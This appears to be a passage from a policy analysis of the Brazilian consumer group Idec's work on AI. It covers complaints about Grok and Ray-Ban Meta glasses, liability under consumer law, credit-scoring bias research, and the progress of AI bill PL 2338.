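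The ANPD's note summarises Hilton's complaint at length and covers Idec's in a sentence about similar complaints. It also records that staff were already monitoring Grok, and their tests began before either complaint arrived. Senacon's part of the recommendation cites federal legislators and two government offices but not Idec. The translated study came too late to affect the January decision, because its introduction cites an article dated 4 February.

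The authorities would very probably have acted without Idec, so it deserves less credit here than for the suspension of Meta's AI training in 2024. Idec strengthened a broad campaign and asked for a stronger remedy than the authorities adopted.

### The Ray-Ban Meta complaint

On 20 August 2026, Idec and Coding Rights, a Brazilian organisation that works on technology and human rights, announced a complaint about the smart glasses to the ANPD, Senacon and the MPF. The glasses had been on sale in Brazil since September 2025 and cost about R$3,300. In their joint statement, the two organisations cited an estimate that the world market would grow from 9.6 million units in 2025 to 13.4 million in 2026, with Meta holding about 76% of sales (Coding Rights, 2026).

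The complaint concedes that phones can film people too, but argues that people can see someone raise a phone and so have a moment to step out of view, cover their face or object. A wearer starts recording by tapping the side of the glasses or, on newer models, with a small gesture detected by a wristband. A light a few millimetres wide blinks while the camera runs, but other people can see it only if they look straight at the glasses in good light. Some wearers also block the light's sensor or modify the hardware, and instructions for doing so are available online.

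The organisations cited a gynaecologist in Salvador who was reported for wearing smart glasses while examining a patient. They argued that the harm falls mainly on women, since most documented cases involve men filming them. Abad said the company had left people who never bought the device to protect themselves from it.

The two groups asked Senacon to investigate whether the glasses were defective or dangerous, whether Meta had informed people properly and whether its practices were abusive. They asked the MPF to open a civil inquiry into gender-based violence, which could lead to a lawsuit. Their most specific requests were to the ANPD. They asked it to inspect the product, demand an impact assessment with a separate section on women and children, and make Meta provide a free channel in Portuguese for people who do not use the glasses. They also asked it to forbid Meta to activate facial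 recognition in Brazil without prior authorisation, with a daily fine if Meta did not comply.

This last request concerned a feature that Meta had not launched. Press reports in February described internal plans for a function called "Name Tag", and inactive facial recognition code remained in the companion app until June. This request probably has the strongest legal case, because software that identifies passers-by clearly uses biometric data and Meta could switch it on through a remote update.

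The statement's broader claim, that the glasses continuously capture sensitive data, is doubtful. The statement itself says that a wearer has to start each recording, and ordinary video of a face, like the photographs in the Meta complaint, is not necessarily biometric. The LGPD can apply to Meta when recordings reach its servers, where contractors may view and label them for AI training. But the law exempts individuals who use data for purely private purposes, so it may not apply to a wearer who keeps a video for himself. Product safety law could fill this gap.

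Meta had already acknowledged that people could hide the light and had released updates to prevent this, but users keep finding new ways to hide it, according to Carneiro (2026), in *Óculos Ray-Ban Meta denunciado à ANPD e MPF por violações de privacidade*. The article includes no reply from Meta to the complaint. None of the three authorities appears to have announced a decision on the glasses by late 2026.

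### Risk without an accident

Idec and Coding Rights stated that the CDC treats anyone affected by a product's risk as a consumer. Their reading is broader than Article 17, which protects "victims of the event". A person can get compensation only if something has happened to them.

In 2021 the Superior Court of Justice held that a buyer who found a foreign body in food could claim moral damages without having eaten any of it, because the exposure was sufficient harm. A patient secretly filmed by her doctor has a stronger claim than that buyer, since the recording violates her privacy even if nobody else sees it. Someone who walks past smart glasses that are not recording has a much weaker claim.

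Senacon can act before a consumer is harmed. Article 8 forbids products that pose risks to consumers' health or safety, except risks that are normal and foreseeable for that type of product. Article 10 forbids suppliers from selling anything they know, or should know, to be highly dangerous.

However, Article 17 extends the meaning of "consumer" only for the CDC's rules on compensation, and Article 8 belongs to a different section. Article 10 may therefore suit Idec better, because it refers to danger to health or safety without specifying whose. But it requires a high degree of danger, so Idec would need evidence of how often wearers film people covertly. So far, Idec has mainly described individual incidents.

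### The wearer's own wrongdoing

A maker is not liable under Article 12 if it proves that the consumer or a third party was exclusively at fault. Meta could argue that a man who secretly films a patient chose to do so himself, and that no camera company controls its customers.

The case law could support either side. The Superior Court of Justice holds banks strictly liable for fraud that third parties commit in banking operations, because fraud is a risk of the business. But in 2020 it held that a São Paulo rail operator was not liable when one passenger sexually assaulted another, because the attack was unconnected with the transport service. Meta would rely on the rail ruling. Idec could answer that the glasses are the means of filming, whereas the train was only the place where the assault happened.

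Meta's defence would depend largely on how the wearer behaved. If the light was working and the victim still had no realistic chance of noticing it, the harm came from ordinary use of the product, and it is hard to argue that the wearer alone was at fault. If the wearer had drilled out the light, Meta's defence would be stronger. But Article 12 takes account of uses that a maker could reasonably expect, and Meta's updates show that the company knew about tampering. They also show that Meta tried to prevent it, although effort alone is no defence under strict liability.

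X would find this defence harder to use. The ANPD reasoned that, even when a user starts the abuse, the harmful image exists only because Grok processes the data. In July 2026 xAI, which develops Grok, sued a user for creating sexual deepfakes of minors (Souza, 2026, *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar ‘deepfakes’ sexuais*). A guilty user is not necessarily the only one at fault, and a supplier that has compensated a victim can try to recover the money from the user.

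### Phones and hidden cameras

Article 8 of the CDC allows normal and foreseeable risks, so phones would not necessarily be defective even if smart glasses were defective because people misuse them to film others. Antonio Herman Benjamin, one of the Code's drafters, distinguished the inherent danger of a product such as a kitchen knife from dangers people don't expect. On similar reasoning, the Superior Court of Justice held in 2010 that cigarettes were not defective, because their danger was inherent and well known.

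Phones are like the knife, since everybody knows that they have cameras and can usually see when someone is filming. Idec's comparison works for normal use of the two devices but not for all covert filming, because a man can film with a phone held at his waist and most phones have no external recording light. The comparison may also weaken as smart glasses become familiar, because Meta could then argue that the public knows what they do. But a passer-by who knows that some glasses contain cameras still cannot tell whether a particular pair is recording her.

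The argument would apply even more clearly to a camera hidden in a pen than to the glasses, and Idec could reasonably accept that result. Dashboard cameras and video doorbells are harder cases because they also film strangers without any visible gesture. One possible test is whether people nearby can tell that a device is filming and, if not, whether a practical change, such as a brighter light or an audible signal, would let them know. Under that test, the remedy for the glasses would be a redesign, which is consistent with the requests that Idec and Coding Rights published, since they did not ask the authorities to ban sales.

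## Liability and credit scoring in Idec's proposals for the AI bill

Redesigning the smart glasses would protect people who have not yet been filmed, but it would not compensate those already harmed. Their compensation depends on who has to pay and what they have to prove. Idec wanted PL 2338/2023, the main AI bill, to make the suppliers and operators of every AI system strictly liable. It also wanted the bill to cover credit scoring, which it has studied since before the bill existed.

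### A refused loan under three rules

Suppose a credit bureau confuses a woman's records with someone else's and gives her a low score. A bank's software uses the score to refuse her a loan. She sees only the refusal, not the error behind it, and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.

| Rule | What she must prove | How the bureau can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Her loss, that the score caused it, and that the bureau was careless | By pointing to a gap in her proof |
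| Presumed fault | Her loss and that the score caused it | By proving that it took reasonable care |
| Strict liability under the CDC | Her loss and that the score caused it | By proving that its service had no defect, or that she or a third party was solely to blame |

Under a fault rule, she would have to find out how the bureau matches records and what a careful bureau would have done differently. She would not have to do this if fault were presumed, but she would lose if the bureau showed that it had tested its system properly and the mistake still occurred. Under strict liability, good testing is no defence. Under all three rules she has to show that the score led to the refusal, which is difficult if the bank gives no reasons, although a judge can shift that burden as well.

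Under joint liability, she can claim the whole sum from either the bureau or the bank, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. Without it, she would have to pursue each company for its own share, and if one were insolvent she would lose that part of the money.

Brazilian law already contains both rules for credit. The Cadastro Positivo is a national system for recording people's payment histories. The law governing it makes the database operator, the source of the data and the business that consults it strictly and jointly liable for harm to the people registered. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice applied the same principle to credit scoring generally, in a ruling meant to settle many lawsuits, about 80,000 in Rio Grande do Sul alone. The court held that companies may score people without their consent but must pay damages if they use excessive or sensitive information, or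 if wrong or outdated data lead to an unjustified refusal of credit.

The woman in the example would therefore have a good case once she showed that the bureau had confused the records. Someone whose data were correct but whose address lowered her score would have a weaker case, because she could not point to a mistake.

### Idec's case for strict liability

An earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, would have made fault-based liability the default. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in 2021, and the Senate then asked a commission of jurists to prepare a replacement. In its 2022 letter to the commission, Idec kept the old bill's sentence on liability almost intact but replaced fault-based liability with strict and joint liability.

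The commission's text became PL 2338 in May 2023. A year later, a Senate draft made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, but only in proportion to their part in the harm. It presumed fault for all other systems. In a submission dated 8 May, Idec (2024) asked the Senate to delete both provisions and apply strict, joint liability to every system.

Idec's main argument was that victims cannot trace the error. An AI system may fail because of poor data, a security breach or something it learned in training, and the developers hold most of the information. Idec thought that even judges understood these systems too poorly for a reversed burden of proof to be enough. The argument about tracing errors does not quite fit presumed fault, which does not require the victim to find the error. Victims have more difficulty when the company produces hundreds of pages of test results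 to prove its care, because neither they nor the judge can tell whether the tests were any good.

Idec also argued that a fault rule would give companies less reason to monitor their products. Such a rule penalises a company for neglecting to test only if a court can determine which tests a careful company would have run, and a new technology may have no accepted standard. A company that avoids looking for defects also creates fewer documents showing that it knew about them. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm either way, so it would have more reason to look. This seems a better argument for Idec's proposal than the difficulty of tracing errors.

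The legal basis is less secure. Brazil's Civil Code imposes strict liability on activities that by their nature create risks for other people, and Idec treated all use of AI as such an activity. Its 2022 letter gave the examples of a self-driving car that runs someone over, a faulty smart lock that lets in a burglar, and hacked toys that put children in danger. These uses are risky, but that does not establish that every use of AI, such as sorting invoices, is risky by nature.

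The Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, strictly liable for harm their agents cause. Idec argued that an ordinary statute cannot replace this strict liability with presumed fault.

The CDC already covers consumers and the Constitution already covers public bodies, so the proposal would mainly have affected private disputes outside consumer relations. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software could have claimed full compensation from either the employer or the software company. A wholesaler that lost money because of a business partner's forecasting program could have claimed compensation even if the partner had been careful.

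### Objections from industry

Industry bodies, including the National Confederation of Industry, opposed the 2024 drafts as too restrictive. Companies and some lawyers objected to the cost of joint liability. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's AI model cannot inspect the model, yet a victim could demand full compensation from the firm. The firm could then claim the money back from the developer, but it might recover little if the developer is abroad or their contract limits such claims.

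Idec answered that the end user is in a weaker position than anyone in the supply chain. This argument is persuasive when the victim is an individual, but less so when the victim is a large company and the supplier is a start-up. Idec's text made no exception for the latter case.

Opponents also warned that strict liability would discourage innovation. Idec replied that it would encourage developers to build safe systems from the start. The CDC has imposed strict liability on suppliers since the early 1990s, and AI companies still sell to Brazilian consumers, so predictions of a mass withdrawal look exaggerated. The European Union has also extended strict product liability to software sold from 9 December 2026. Its rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, whereas Idec's proposal covered every kind of harm, including a refused loan. In 2025 the EU withdrew a separate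 proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

Another objection was that a special rule for AI might conflict with the CDC. The Senate's draft did conflict with it, because the draft made companies liable only for their own share of the harm, while the CDC makes them liable for all of it. Idec's version avoided the conflict by explicitly citing the CDC and adopting its approach. However, Idec also wrote that Brazilian law already dealt adequately with liability and that only the technology was new. An opponent could agree and conclude that the AI bill needed no liability rule.

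### Idec's work on credit scores

Idec has published a study, *Pontuação de crédito e direitos dos consumidores*, and run a campaign called Caixa Preta do Crédito ("credit's black box"). In 2022 it published a free book, *O consumidor na era da pontuação de crédito*, edited by Juliana Oms. Much of this work explains to consumers their rights and how to deal with discrimination, data leaks and a lack of information about their scores.

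In July 2019, as the Cadastro Positivo began to enrol people automatically, Idec wrote to the credit bureaus' national association. The letter, *Dados dos consumidores no Cadastro Positivo* (2019), asked for a specific list of the data and sources behind each score, including any that the law did not mention, and set a ten-day deadline. Idec wanted to know whether the bureaus were complying with the law, which forbids the databases to record sensitive information such as ethnic origin, health and political convictions, as well as anything unrelated to credit risk. The following year Idec proposed a panel on credit scoring at Brazil's Internet Forum, according to Comitê Gestor da Internet's *Pontuação de crédito, proteção de dados, transparência* (2020).

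In a chapter of the 2022 book, Bianca Kremer argues that employers should not use credit analysis when hiring because it judges people by the characteristics of their group, which she calls statistical discrimination. Her objection is strong for hiring, since a person's debts are a poor predictor of how well they would work. It needs limits when applied to lending, because every credit score uses the behaviour of similar people to predict what one person will do.

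Scoring can also help borrowers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Análise dos efeitos do Cadastro Positivo* reports an estimate that about 41% of people moved to a lower-risk band when bureaus added the new payment histories to their scores. The companies that manage the databases produced the estimate, and they have an interest in the result. Still, a record of bills paid on time plausibly helps people who previously had no record. The choice of data therefore matters more than whether lenders use scores.

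### What the 83% figure means

In its 2024 submission, Idec told senators that using the first three digits of the postcode in credit scores had produced an 83% correlation with where non-white people live. It said this had been demonstrated in the algorithms of Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, and called it the first public documentation of algorithmic racism in Brazilian credit.

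The figure comes from research by Ramon Vilarino, who also wrote a chapter for Idec's book. In *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, Vilarino and Vicente (2020) built an experimental model using real data on 98,698 people. They did not test the score that Serasa Experian sells to lenders. Vicente was affiliated with Experian's Latin American research laboratory, which supported the work. This may explain why Idec described the model as Serasa's.

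The model predicted whether a person would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment of over R$100 within a year. It used ten pieces of information, including age, credit history, payment habits and the first three digits of the postcode, which identify an area larger than a neighbourhood but smaller than a state. The data did not include race.

Vilarino and Vicente then used a technique called SHAP to measure how much the postcode contributed to each prediction. SHAP compares a model's predictions with and without a given piece of information, across all combinations of the others, and averages the differences. They averaged the postcode's contribution for each area and found a correlation of 0.83 with the share of residents who had described themselves as non-white in the 2010 census. The more non-white residents an area had, the more its postcode tended to raise the predicted risk of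 default.

The figure of 0.83 is the correlation between an area's racial composition and the effect of its postcode on the model's predictions. Squaring it gives about 0.69, so racial composition could statistically account for roughly 69% of the variation in that effect between areas. The figure does not mean that the model rejected 83% of non-white applicants or was 83% biased. The correlation between racial composition and the model's overall predictions was much lower, at 0.48, because the other nine pieces of information also affected those predictions. The comparison is between areas, not individuals, and a white and a black resident of the same area have the same postcode.

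The result is still troubling because a lender that used the postcode would in effect have been using the racial composition of the applicant's area. Vilarino and Vicente showed this in two further tests. When they gave people in São Paulo state a postcode from Bahia and changed nothing else, 99.8% of the scores fell. About 36% of people in São Paulo are non-white, compared with 78% in Bahia. When the researchers replaced the postcode with the percentage of non-white residents in the area, the model performed almost identically.

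The experiment does not separate race from poverty. Bahia is also poorer than São Paulo, and the postcode may partly reflect local incomes or unemployment. A lender could say that it was measuring economic risk and that race was incidental.

That answer would not be enough by itself under the article on discrimination that Idec wanted to restore to the bill. The article prohibited apparently neutral criteria that put a group at a disadvantage, unless the company could show a reasonable and legitimate justification. The lender would need to show how much less accurate its predictions became without the postcode. If the difference were small, the justification would be hard to defend. Vilarino and Vicente ranked the postcode among the model's most important inputs but did not report results for a model with no location data.

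### The right to an explanation and a review

A borrower cannot challenge the use of her postcode unless she knows about it. The Cadastro Positivo law entitles her to know the main elements and criteria behind a risk assessment, but protects business secrets. The Superior Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2014 that consumers could ask which data a company had used but not see its formula. Centoducatte writes in *Credit protection and consent* that Brazilian courts allow scoring without consent if it is transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

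In 2022 Idec asked for much more, arguing that a credit bureau should disclose the weight of each factor, the correlations its system had found and the categories in which it had placed the consumer. In Vilarino and Vicente's experiment, the weights would have shown that the model relied heavily on postcode, while a list of inputs would have shown only that the model used it. Bureaus could reasonably object that publishing every weight would help competitors and people trying to manipulate their scores, but telling each applicant the main reasons for her own result would reveal much less.

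Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to a review of decisions made "solely" by automated means, and it expressly covers credit profiles. If a company withholds information by citing trade secrets, the ANPD may audit its system for discrimination. The original 2018 law required a human to carry out the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement, and when Congress tried to restore it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, partly because he thought it would interfere with credit-risk analysis and reduce lending. Companies may therefore use another automated system to carry out the review.

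In 2022 Idec proposed a right to review by a person, in wording it described as similar to the original LGPD. Its text also left out the word "solely", which could matter a great deal because a bank can currently argue that Article 20 does not apply if an employee approved the refusal, even if the employee just followed the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling does not bind Brazilian courts, but European law strongly influenced the LGPD.

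The ANPD took public comments on automated decisions between November 2024 and January 2025, and published a technical note on the responses later in 2025. It does not appear to have issued binding rules on Article 20 by late 2026.

### What the Senate accepted

The Senate passed PL 2338 on 10 December 2024. The bill bans some uses of AI, sets extra requirements for high-risk systems and makes the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulators.

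| Issue | Idec's request in 2022 | Idec's request in 2024 | Senate text | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict and joint for all AI | The same | The CDC for consumers, the Civil Code and other laws for everyone else | Partly |
| Credit scoring | An explanation of each score | Add it to the high-risk list | Not named on the list | No |
| Explanation | For decisions that affect consumers | For all systems | For high-risk systems | Partly |
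| Human review | For consumer relations and decisions affecting fundamental rights | For all systems | For high-risk systems | Partly |
| Live remote biometric identification in public | A total ban, also covering emotion recognition and similar tools | A ban without exceptions | A ban with several exceptions for policing | No |
| Open systems | No specific request | No exemption | Apparently lighter rules instead of an exemption | Partly |
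| Discrimination | Correct bias or stop using the system | Restore a specific right | A right to non-discrimination and correction of bias | Largely |

The Senate's liability rules are better for consumers than for other victims. Consumers keep all their rights under the CDC. For other victims, the Senate dropped the rule Idec disliked, which made companies only proportionally liable, but it also dropped guaranteed strict liability for high-risk systems. Courts must instead decide which liability rule applies, considering the system's autonomy and risk. They must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or would find the case excessively difficult to prove. A rejected job applicant might therefore have had a simpler claim under the May draft that Idec criticised.

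The omission of credit scoring matters more because the Senate limited the rights to explanation and human review to high-risk systems. The bill's original 2023 version had listed credit scoring as high-risk, as the EU's AI Act does, so Idec was trying to restore that classification. Credit scoring might still count as high-risk, because the Senate's list includes systems that decide who gets access to essential private services. A regulator could decide that credit is one of these services, but banks would probably contest this.

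The exceptions on biometrics cover criminal investigations with a judge's permission, searches for missing people, suspects caught in the act and the recapture of fugitives. Each has an understandable purpose, but a camera network used to find fugitives has to scan everyone who walks past. Idec had warned in May that such exceptions could almost become the rule.

Idec lobbied alongside other members of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian organisations that work on digital rights. The coalition supported passing the bill but objected to parts of it, including the exceptions for facial recognition. Other members made many of the same requests as Idec, so it is difficult to attribute changes such as the restored right to non-discrimination to any one of them. The demand to treat credit scoring as high-risk, which the Senate did not accept, reflects Idec's expertise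 more closely.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies has had the bill since early 2025 but has not produced its own version. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that the text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate. An agreement would save time, because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

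In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still presenting the digital economy as an opportunity Brazil could not miss. The Chamber does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. Because the bill came from the Senate, it will not lapse when the current legislature ends in early 2027, but newly elected deputies may want to change it.

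Consumers might get some of what Idec wants from another bill. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The text includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for algorithmic discrimination. If it became law in that form, a borrower who was refused credit might get a person to reconsider the decision, even if credit scoring were never added to the AI bill's high-risk list.
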